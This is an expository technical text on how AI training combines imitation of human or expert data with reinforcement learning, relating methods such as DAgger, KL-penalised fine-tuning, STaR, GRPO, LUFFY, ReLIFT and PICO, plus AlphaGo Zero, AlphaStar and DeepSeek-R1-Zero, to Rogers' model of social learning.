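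If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is about 0.006%. The first model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of a success to learn from, and the second needs about 690,000. At one cent per attempt, the first model's attempts cost 69 cents and the second's cost nearly 7,000 dollars.

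Pretraining meets the condition that Boyd and Richerson found for copying to raise mean fitness, because a pretrained prior reduces the effort of trial and error itself. The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* points out that spreading the effort of an invention among those who copy it is not enough alone to give anyone a reason to invent.

The payoff of trial and error, to which Rogers' equilibrium always returns, is then no longer fixed. With the values used earlier (w = b = 1, c = 0.5), a trial-and-error learner has a fitness of 1.5. If copying first cut the cost of its trials by 90%, its fitness would be 1.95. Part of this advantage would survive a change in the environment. A snerdwump's copied behavior is useless once its environment switches, but a model whose facts are out of date can still read a question, do arithmetic and write code.

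Le groups training on a model's own reasoning that reached a verified answer with critical social learning. Ehn and Laland's individual refiner, which copies first and then always tries to improve, may be a closer match, because in reinforcement learning the model usually attempts every task it is given, including those where its copied behaviour was already good.

A prior also makes some attempts rarer. In 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would play one time in 10,000. A program that only sampled moves from a human prior with those odds would have less than a 1% chance of trying it in 64 attempts. AlphaGo had first trained on human games, then played against itself, trying moves that looked promising but uncertain.

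Commentators disagree about how much of a finished language model's ability comes from each training stage. One online essay is titled *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, and its commenters differ over how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes behaviour learned in earlier training. The calculation above does not settle how much each stage contributes, because a model might need its prior to get a first success and still gain most of its final skill from the training that followed.

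### A rule by domain

In Rogers' model, copying spreads only if (1 − u)(1 − s) is greater than 1 − c, where s is the fitness penalty for copying. When s is zero, the condition is that u is smaller than c. A planner can use the same condition to decide whether there should be any copying, because the first few copiers hardly affect anyone else, so the population gains from them only if they gain themselves. Once copying has spread, the planner and the individual favor different amounts of it.

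Rogers assumed that trial and error always finds the right behaviour. In AI training, this depends on the test. If the test picks the right behaviour with probability a, the benefit of a trial in his payoff table falls from b to b(2a − 1), since wrong behaviour does as much harm as right behaviour does good. A trial is then better than copying something that was right when people last checked it if 2a − 1 − c is greater than (1 − u)(1 − s). Suppose s is 0 and c is 0.1. Trials are better once u exceeds 0.1 if the test is perfect, but only once u exceeds 0.3 if it is right 90% of the time, so a less accurate test is a reason to copy more.

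The table applies this reasoning to four domains, taking c as the cost for an AI model that already has a prior. The entries are inferred from Rogers' model, not measured.

| Domain | Cost of a trial | Speed of change | Quality of the test | What the condition favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with checkable proofs | Low | None for proved results | Nearly perfect | Copying known results, trials for new ones |
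| Software | Low in a test environment | Fast | Good but incomplete | Many trials, starting from copied code |
| Medicine | Very high | Moderate | Slow and noisy | Copying |
| Social norms | Moderate | Varies with place and period | Other people's reactions | Copying the people concerned |

In mathematics, good tests alone do not settle whether a model should copy or learn by trial and error. A proved theorem stays proved, so u is zero and a model has no reason to rediscover the proof if copying it takes less effort. An unproved theorem has no proof to copy, and a program that checks every step makes trial and error unusually safe. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

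Software favours learning by trial, because a model can run its code and check within seconds whether it works. Copied code also goes out of date quickly, for instance when a new version of a library removes a function. But a program can pass its tests and still have a security flaw they don't cover, so established practice remains useful where the tests cover little.

In medicine, a trial may harm a patient, and its result may take years to appear and be hard to tell from chance. This puts c close to 1, so copying is better unless medical knowledge is overturned in almost every generation. Developers can run millions of harmless trials on examination questions, but the answer key records what doctors already believe. A model that learns from it gets better at agreeing with doctors, which improves patients' health only as far as the doctors are right. Trials on patients are still needed,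 and these are mostly clinical studies run by people, whose findings models then copy.

Social norms fit the model least well. Rogers warned that the model was probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because the success of such behaviour usually depends on what others are doing. For example, driving on the left is correct where everyone else does it. For a convention like this, copying the majority is a way to find the correct answer, and there is no separate fact about the environment that a lone learner could discover.

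Anna Rogers makes a related point about language in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Rogers argues that games, where information is freely available, are a poor guide to language, because a model can't avoid depending on people when human knowledge is a large part of what it has to represent.

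An AI agent can still learn norms by trial and error, but it has to try its behavior out on people. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that human norms develop through interaction, observation, rewards and sanctions, and suggests letting an agent's experience among people shape how it resolves conflicts between its objectives. Such trials can offend or mislead someone, and what the agent learns in one community may not apply in another. A model trained to imitate text from many places has a similar problem, because the most common norm in that text may not be the norm of the person it is talking to.

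## Training methods that combine imitation with reinforcement learning

AI developers combine copying with trial and error in several ways, most of which resemble one of the learning rules described above. The amount of copying depends on a fixed weight, a schedule, or a measurement of how often the AI fails on its own. An AI that learns only by imitation can make errors that lead it into situations where it has nothing to copy, a weakness that none of the models of copying described so far includes.

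### Why pure imitation drifts

Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying recordings of a human driver. The recordings mostly show the car near the middle of the road. If the program makes a small error and the car moves towards the verge, the program is in a situation the recordings don't cover. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes the car further off course.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe this problem and a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Ross and Bagnell had already shown that a learner that errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps.

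A simple case shows why mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step until its first mistake, and then errs at every step after that. It makes 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200 steps, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes. A learner that recovered immediately would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

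Language models have the same problem. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a text that someone else wrote, but when it writes an answer, it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. Ross and colleagues cite an example of this set-up in which mistakes also grow with the square of the length.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

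1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to imitate it.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached.
3. The developer adds these answers to the data and trains a new learner on everything collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the learner that performs best on a separate check.

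The expert can also take control part of the time in step 2, because early learners make many mistakes and reach situations that will not matter later. The expert's average share of control must shrink to zero over the rounds, but letting the expert control only the first round often works best.

With enough training rounds, DAgger's total loss on a task of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to T. If one wrong action, such as steering off a cliff, can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

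DAgger needs an expert that can respond to any situation, and it never tests whether the expert is right. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner trained to reproduce a fixed expert's actions can't outperform the expert. To do better, it needs another signal, such as a reward.

### Blending reward with closeness to the prior

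One way to use both signals is to reward a pretrained model for good answers and charge it for moving away from its prior. The charge is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a policy π and a prior π₀, the divergence is the sum, over all possible answers y, of

π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero when the two agree, and large when the policy often gives answers that the prior considered unlikely. Training then maximises

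average reward − β × divergence from the prior

where β is a weight the developer chooses. The policy that achieves the maximum gives each answer the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)Z/π₀(y)), and substitute it into the objective. The prior cancels out, leaving β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result was already known in other fields.

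*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The model before fine-tuning is the prior, and the rewards act as evidence. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise describes fine-tuning a model towards a reward as essentially a problem of Bayesian inference.

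Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. The prior gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, a partly right answer 29% of the time and the best answer 1% of the time. The rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.5, multiplying the prior probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e² gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.07. Dividing by their sum, 1.56, gives new probabilities of 45%, 50% and 5%.

| β | Wrong answer | Partly right answer | Best answer | Average reward | Divergence from prior |
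|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 40% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% | 0.92 | 3.58 |

The best answer stays rare until β is quite small, then quickly becomes common. It overtakes the partly right answer when β falls below about 0.15, where the reward difference divided by β (0.5/β) equals the logarithm of the ratio of their priors (ln 29). If the prior gave the best answer zero probability, no reward could make it appear.

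Here a fixed weight, β, sets the balance for every answer. Rogers' model implies that a learner should copy less where knowledge goes out of date quickly, but β does not depend on how reliable the prior is on a given question. A β that suits questions where the prior is good will keep the model too close to the prior on questions where the prior is outdated.

The formula also describes the end point of perfect training. Real training may never reach it, because a model learns nothing about an answer it hasn't tried.

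Many developers now leave the penalty out. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this as a growing trend in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, and they set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the same in *When All Rollouts Fail*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives similar results to stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the prior.

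Without the penalty, methods such as PPO and GRPO still limit how far each update moves the model from its previous version. With the limits that Wang and colleagues use, raising a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its earlier value in one update does not further improve the training objective. But ten such updates in a row could make the token about 12 times as likely, so these limits do not keep the model close to its prior. Dropping the penalty therefore also removes some protection against faulty rewards.

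### Fading out a teacher

A learner may need a teacher most at the beginning, when its own attempts rarely succeed. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore adds a second term to the usual reinforcement learning error:

total error = reinforcement learning error + λₖ × mismatch with the teacher

The mismatch is a cross-entropy, the error measure used in pretraining, but computed against the teacher's action probabilities instead of human text. The weight λₖ can change with each update k. The student chooses its own actions, and the training program compares its action probabilities with the teacher's in the situations it reaches. The teacher is a temporary guide to help the student earn more reward, so the student does not have to end up behaving like the teacher.

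DeepMind used this method for AdA, an agent that learned to adapt to new tasks in a simulated world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that a teacher guided AdA for the first four billion steps of training. The teacher had 23 million weights, and AdA had up to 265 million. The teacher had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, so a small model did much of the compute-heavy early training that the larger one would otherwise have needed.

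It is hard to know when the expert should hand control to the learner. Affinita and colleagues tested several approaches on 34 simulated tasks, which included controlling virtual bodies and finding keys and doors in a grid world. They deliberately used imperfect experts, which on average reached about 60% to 70% of the best return. All learners used PPO and trained for 20 million steps. In one set of runs, the expert's share of control fell linearly to zero over the first 1, 2.5 or 5 million steps. None of these schedules worked well on every task.

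Their own method adjusts the expert's share during training. It divides each episode (one attempt at a task) into blocks of 100 steps and randomly assigns each block to the expert or the learner. The expert's share, λ, rises if the expert's blocks earn more than the learner's and falls if they earn less. The learner also imitates the expert during the expert's blocks. The blocks need to be long because the result of a single step depends mostly on what happens afterwards, so a step-by-step comparison would be mostly noise.

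The comparison alone does not always remove the expert. When the learner matches the expert, both earn the same reward and λ does not change. Affinita and colleagues therefore penalize each use of the expert, much as a penalty on copying lowers the share of copiers in Rogers' model. Without the penalty, the expert kept some control until the end of training on 13 of 25 control tasks. When the penalty was too high, the learner stopped using the expert before it had helped much.

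The table gives the median number of steps a learner took to reach 75% of the best final return on a task, and its average final return relative to the best method.

| Method | Steps to target (millions) | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expert share | 5.1 | 0.96 |
| Expert starts each episode, for a shrinking part of it | 5.8 | 0.89 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 0.83 |
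| Expert share fades over 1 million steps | 7.0 | 0.82 |
| Expert share fades over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 | 0.85 |
| Expert share fades over 5 million steps | 8.7 | 0.86 |
| Kickstarting | 10.1 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 11.9 | 0.67 |

The learned share also depended on the expert's quality. On a pole-balancing task, the expert planned with a model of the equipment that ranged from accurate to badly wrong. The expert's share reached zero after 9.8 million steps with the accurate model and after 2.2 million with the worst one.

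A learner can gain even from an expert that always fails, if it is free to depart from the expert's example where that example fails. In one task, a point had to cross a slippery lake full of holes. The expert planned a short route that passed too close to the holes, and it never reached the goal. A learner using reinforcement learning alone never left the start. The learner with the adjustable share kept the expert's general route but stayed clear of the holes, and reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts. Kickstarting reached it in 4%, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning never did. A strong pull towards the expert prevents the learner from departing from a poor example, and Affinita and colleagues found that too heavy a weight on imitation held learners back.

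### Copying first, then testing

The copy-first learner in the earlier models tests what it has copied and keeps it if it works. In filtered imitation, developers similarly test a pretrained language model's attempts at a problem and train it further only on those that pass.

A well-known version is the Self-Taught Reasoner, from *STaR* (2022). It needs a large set of questions with correct answers, but not the reasoning that leads to them:

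1. The model sees a few worked examples and then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. Developers fine-tune the model on the reasoning from steps 2 and 3, and repeat the process with the improved model.

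*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the fine-tuning in step 4 as ordinary supervised training. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR with later work by Singh and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, and uses the same loop to teach models how to search for a solution.

In this family of methods, the test used to filter the model's attempts sets the balance between imitation and reinforcement, because it determines how much of the model's existing behaviour is kept. These methods work only if some attempts succeed for the right reasons. *STaR* reports that the first round fails unless the model already does better than chance. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

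Another failure comes from lucky guesses, which pass a filter that checks only the final answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 20% of questions and guesses on the rest. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, half of the guesses are right, so the filter keeps 60% of the outputs, and two-thirds of those contain worthless reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, only about one kept output in 250 is a lucky guess. Training on correct answers alone can also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as putting accuracy first and often damaging calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

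Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows the same order, since the model has already copied from people in pretraining and then tests its attempts. Unlike STaR, it also learns from attempts that fail. In GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model makes a group of attempts at each question, often eight. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

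(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

When all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero, so here too the model learns nothing from the question. Yan and colleagues saw this when they trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on an easy and a hard set of problems. Reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but on the hard set the rewards fell to zero.

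This method doesn't directly control how close the model stays to its prior unless the developer adds a KL penalty. The distance depends on how many updates the model receives and which of its attempts succeed. Repeated updates can also stop exploration. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are, fell almost to zero after about 200 updates. A model in that state writes nearly the same thing on each attempt, so more attempts help little.

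### Trying first, and copying after failure

An expert's solution should be most useful on questions that a model always gets wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions, then compared the two on 1,000 questions, sorted by how many times in eight attempts the original model had answered correctly.

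Reinforcement learning did better on questions that the original model solved at least three times out of eight, and fine-tuning did better on questions it had never solved. But fine-tuning also made the model fail some questions it could previously answer, and reinforcement learning did not. These results support a try-first learner, which copies only when its own attempts fail.

#### ReLIFT and LUFFY

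Ma and colleagues built on this finding with ReLIFT, which trains a model mainly by reinforcement learning. Whenever all the model's attempts at a question fail, ReLIFT adds the question to a list, together with a solution from a stronger model or a person. It keeps only solutions with the correct final answer. Once the list fills a batch, the model gets one fine-tuning update on it. The model therefore imitates often at the start, when it fails often, and less as it improves.

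When Ma and colleagues added a fine-tuning update after every reinforcement learning update, training collapsed, probably because the two kinds of update changed the model in conflicting ways. Fine-tuning on questions the model failed gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning at regular intervals or on questions it could already solve.

Yan and colleagues put expert solutions directly into the groups of attempts. In their method, LUFFY, each group contains seven attempts by the model and one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The expert's solution is correct, so its reward is 1. If m of the model's seven attempts are also correct, the expert's advantage is

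1 − (1 + m)/8 = (7 − m)/8

The strength of imitation is 0.875 when the model fails every time, 0.5 when it succeeds three times, and zero when it succeeds every time. Because this strength depends on how often the model fails, the developer does not need to set a schedule for it.

The first version of this method gave the weakest updates to the tokens in an expert's solution that the model would hardly ever choose. The size of each update was limited by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for the token. This limit is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. As a result, the model quickly reinforced the parts of the solution it was already likely to produce and learned little from the unfamiliar parts, which were the ones it needed to learn. It made large early gains but soon stopped improving and ended up level with reinforcement learning alone. Yan and colleagues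 corrected this by multiplying the update by 0.1/(p + 0.1)², which makes it about eight times as large at p = 0.01 and reduces it to just over a quarter of its original size at p = 0.5.

#### Solutions that the model could have written itself

Wang and colleagues argue that expert solutions are often too unlike the model's own writing to teach it much. When all eight attempts at a question fail, their method, PICO, produces one more with help from a teacher model that can see the expert's solution. Otherwise, it leaves reinforcement learning unchanged.

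At each token, PICO makes a shortlist of tokens that are likely under both the teacher and the student, and samples from it using the student's relative probabilities. Suppose the student gives four tokens probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the teacher's list contains only the 30% and 15% tokens. PICO then samples one of those two, with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The divergence from the student's usual policy at that step is −ln(0.45), or 0.80, because the shortlist keeps 45% of the student's probability. If the shortlist keeps too little, PICO lengthens the teacher's list until the shortlist keeps enough. If that fails, PICO samples from the student without a shortlist.

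If the finished attempt is correct, it replaces one of the eight failures. In the experiments, this produced a correct attempt for up to 80% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. The teacher was a small model with 4 billion weights, so most of its advantage came from seeing the solution.

The size of the benefit varied across three research teams' comparisons. The table shows the average accuracy they measured. The teams used different tests, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

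| Training method | Yan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.0% | 31.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 44.1% | 49.0% | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 50.8% | – | – |
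| LUFFY | 50.1% | 50.9% | 29.8% | 33.6% |
| ReLIFT | – | 52.6% | 23.2% | 31.7% |
| PICO | – | – | 32.0% | 35.4% |

LUFFY beat reinforcement learning alone in all four columns, by 1.8 to 4.6 points. ReLIFT led by 5.7 points in its developers' tests, but in tests by Wang and colleagues it matched reinforcement learning alone on the larger model and scored 4.7 points below it on the smaller one. Each method did best in its developers' own paper. The models and training data also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the discrepancy comes from the methods themselves.

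Comparisons with other people's models can also overstate a method's benefit. Yan and colleagues report that their method, LUFFY, gained 6.4 points over the best earlier published model, but 4.6 over their own run of reinforcement learning alone. On three tests outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8%, compared with 57.3% for that run.

Copying only after failure reduced the amount of expert material. ReLIFT used about 8,600 expert solutions and 416 hours of GPU time, while LUFFY used 46,000 solutions and 584 hours. This is consistent with the rule for try-first learners, which favours trying first when copying takes many resources and trials take few.

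PICO's internal comparisons give the best evidence that the form of help matters. When the teacher wrote the extra solution by itself, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 33.8% on four mathematics tests, barely above the 32.7% for reinforcement learning alone. When the student chose from the shared shortlist, the average was 37.2%. PICO also raised the average success rate from 67.5% to 74.3% in two simulated worlds where an agent carries out household tasks or science experiments.

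#### When to bring in the expert

Other methods give the help before or after reinforcement learning. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) first fine-tunes the model on solutions that mix its own reasoning with an expert's, so that it can already solve some of the hard problems when reinforcement learning begins. *Generalist Meets Specialists* (2026) gives the help afterwards, to an agent that analyses traffic scenes. A teacher with the same tools, but without the reference answers, solves every question on which the trained agent's average reward is below 0.8. The agent then trains on the solutions that pass a filter. It therefore copies when its performance is below a threshold, much as Ehn and Laland's try-first learner does.

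Wang and colleagues also tested Prefix-RFT, which gives the model the opening of an expert's solution and lets it finish the solution. This method did worse than reinforcement learning alone on both Qwen3 models. The researchers suggest that a model may learn to continue from a point it could never have reached by itself.

Most of these methods set the balance by how often the model fails, which is a noisy signal when the model makes only eight attempts. A model that solves a question 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and the program will then bring in an expert for a question the model could have learned alone. More attempts would make the signal clearer but require more computing. The methods also need a reliable way to recognise failure, which is why nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers. The models were small, with at most 8 billion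 weights, so the experiments don't show how much the strongest models would gain from expert help.

### Improving across generations

Each method so far trains one model, with help from people or an existing model. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether agents trained by reinforcement learning could accumulate skill over several generations, as people do in cumulative culture. To count as a success, the last generation had to do better than a single agent with as much total experience as all the generations together.

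They used three small problems. In one, the agent had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it moved around a 7-by-7 grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of it, and had to visit goals in an unknown order. The third was a version of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the agent looked for a short route through several cities, some or all of which it couldn't see.

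In the version that resembles ordinary training, each generation starts with random weights and learns as follows:

1. Several new agents train separately, each in a copy of the environment that also contains an agent from the previous generation.
2. The old agent no longer learns, but the new one can watch what it does.
3. At the start of training the old agent is always visible. The chance of seeing it falls in a straight line to zero, so by the end the new agent is on its own.
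4. The next generation watches the agents that have just finished training, in most of the experiments only the best of them.

The new agent's training loss has no term for imitation. The agent is rewarded only for its own performance, so it learns to copy only as much as copying helps. In kickstarting, by contrast, the developer sets how strongly the agent is trained to imitate the teacher.

On the digit problem, one generation of this process beat a single agent trained for as long as five generations. On the grid, the generations together beat a single agent trained for as long as four generations. On the travelling salesperson problem, the agents beat the single agent after two generations but improved little after that.

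Part of the gain comes from starting afresh, because an agent that trains for a long time tends to settle early on a mediocre strategy. Cook and colleagues found that resetting the last layers of a single agent's network also helped it escape such a strategy, but combining resets with learning from earlier generations worked better than either alone. A new generation can therefore learn from its predecessors without being committed to their habits.

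In another version, the agents' weights stay fixed and each generation learns only in its working memory, over a few consecutive trials. The agents first practised learning from demonstrators that had full information about the task but sometimes made mistakes, and later outperformed them. On the digit problem, the agents improved less across generations if the demonstrators had been too accurate, apparently because they came to rely on copying and explored too little. If the demonstrators had been too erratic, the agents did not learn to copy well.

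The agents resemble Ehn and Laland's individual refiner, because they copy at first and then always try for themselves. They avoid the decline that Le measured in language models trained on their predecessors' text, because each generation can check what it copied against its own rewards. But the experiments hid the old agent on a fixed schedule, which did not suit every task. On the grid, performance usually dipped in the last trial or two, when the new agents had little or no demonstration. Cook and colleagues suggest letting a learned curriculum decide when an agent should watch others and when it should work alone. Their experiments were also small, taking 8 to 30 minutes on a few graphics processors, and the puzzles gave immediate and accurate rewards.

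## Experiments on how far reinforcement learning goes beyond human data

Most of the training methods described so far start with a model that has already learned from people, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from that earlier learning. A few research teams have tested this by removing the human data or varying how much of it an AI system gets. The earliest of these tests used games.

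### Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo trained on human games before playing against itself. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and trained on no human games.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero simulated 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that its network rated as likely or promising. Training then adjusted the network to predict which moves the search had favoured and who had won the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave it better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by imitation, but it imitated the results of its own search.

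For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves in a large collection of human games. It got 60.4% of them right, more than any earlier program, and at first it played better than AlphaGo Zero. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating it, although the human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. Pretraining similarly teaches a language model to predict human text, and in Go, accuracy at predicting human moves was a poor guide to how well a network played.

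That experiment compared imitation alone with reinforcement learning alone. AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, used both. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games. The table gives the programs' Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games first? | Elo rating |
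|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network, playing without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The second match doesn't show whether starting from human games does lasting harm, because AlphaGo Master not only started from human games but also used hand-designed input features and an older way of evaluating positions.

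If starting from human data did hold AlphaGo Master back, Ehn and Laland's model of cumulative culture doesn't cover this case. In their model, each level of an axe builds on the one below, so a learner that copies first and then improves never has to unlearn anything. Human Go knowledge may not build up this way. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then moved on to previously unknown variations. It learned only much later in its training to handle "ladders", long capturing sequences that beginners learn early.

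### Why games favour learning without people

Trials in Go take little time or money. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move and played 29 million games in its longer run. The rules never change, so nothing it learned went out of date, and they determine the winner without error. In terms of Rogers' model, copying has little benefit under these conditions.

Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero successes to learn from in its first games, because one player wins even when both choose moves at random. Its opponent was always a version of itself, so the games became harder only as it improved. A language model that fails a mathematics problem in all eight attempts has no success to learn from, and the problem's difficulty does not adjust to its ability.

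AlphaGo Zero, too, started with some knowledge of Go. Its developers gave it the complete rules, which it used to simulate the position after any series of moves. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change a position's value.

### StarCraft, where random exploration fails

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. It also has fixed rules and a clear winner, but Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that human data was critical to good performance. A player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and makes thousands of decisions in a game of roughly ten minutes.

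They give the example of an AI player that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Partial attempts make the player lose more often, so reinforcement learning discourages them long before the player can use aircraft well enough to benefit. Each self-play game still has a winner, but the winner has almost never discovered how to use aircraft.

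AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. With imitation alone, it was rated above 84% of ranked human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, in which it played against a growing collection of other AI players, it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar used human data in three ways. Its weights started from the version trained to imitate human players, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from that version's choices. It also sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each on an internal Elo scale, where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418.

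| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitating version | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent played worse than the easiest opponent that comes with the game. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning that only started from human play gained just 84 points over plain imitation, compared with 464 when the penalty also kept the agent close to human play throughout training. A likely reason is that an agent without the penalty soon drops strategies that it plays badly at first, and then cannot find them again.

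These tests used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a limited amount of training. The version without human data might have improved with more training. All the agents in the full run began with imitation (Google DeepMind, 2019), so it did not test that possibility.

### A language model that skipped the demonstrations

The closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they skipped supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

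R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format, without judging the reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. A small KL penalty discouraged the model from diverging from a reference model, but the developers replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to its original prior.

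R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although it was given no demonstrations of how to do so.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, R1-Zero began with everything it had learned in pretraining, including how people write out proofs and correct themselves. Its starting score of 15.6% came from that training. With random weights, the chance of producing a particular five-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would be one in 10²⁵, so trial and error would have produced no correct answers to reinforce. R1-Zero is therefore a test of whether a model needs human demonstrations after pretraining, and it did very well on mathematics without them.

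R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did less well at writing and general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers brought back imitation. They fine-tuned on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. They fine-tuned again on a mixture of the model's own best answers and other data, about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

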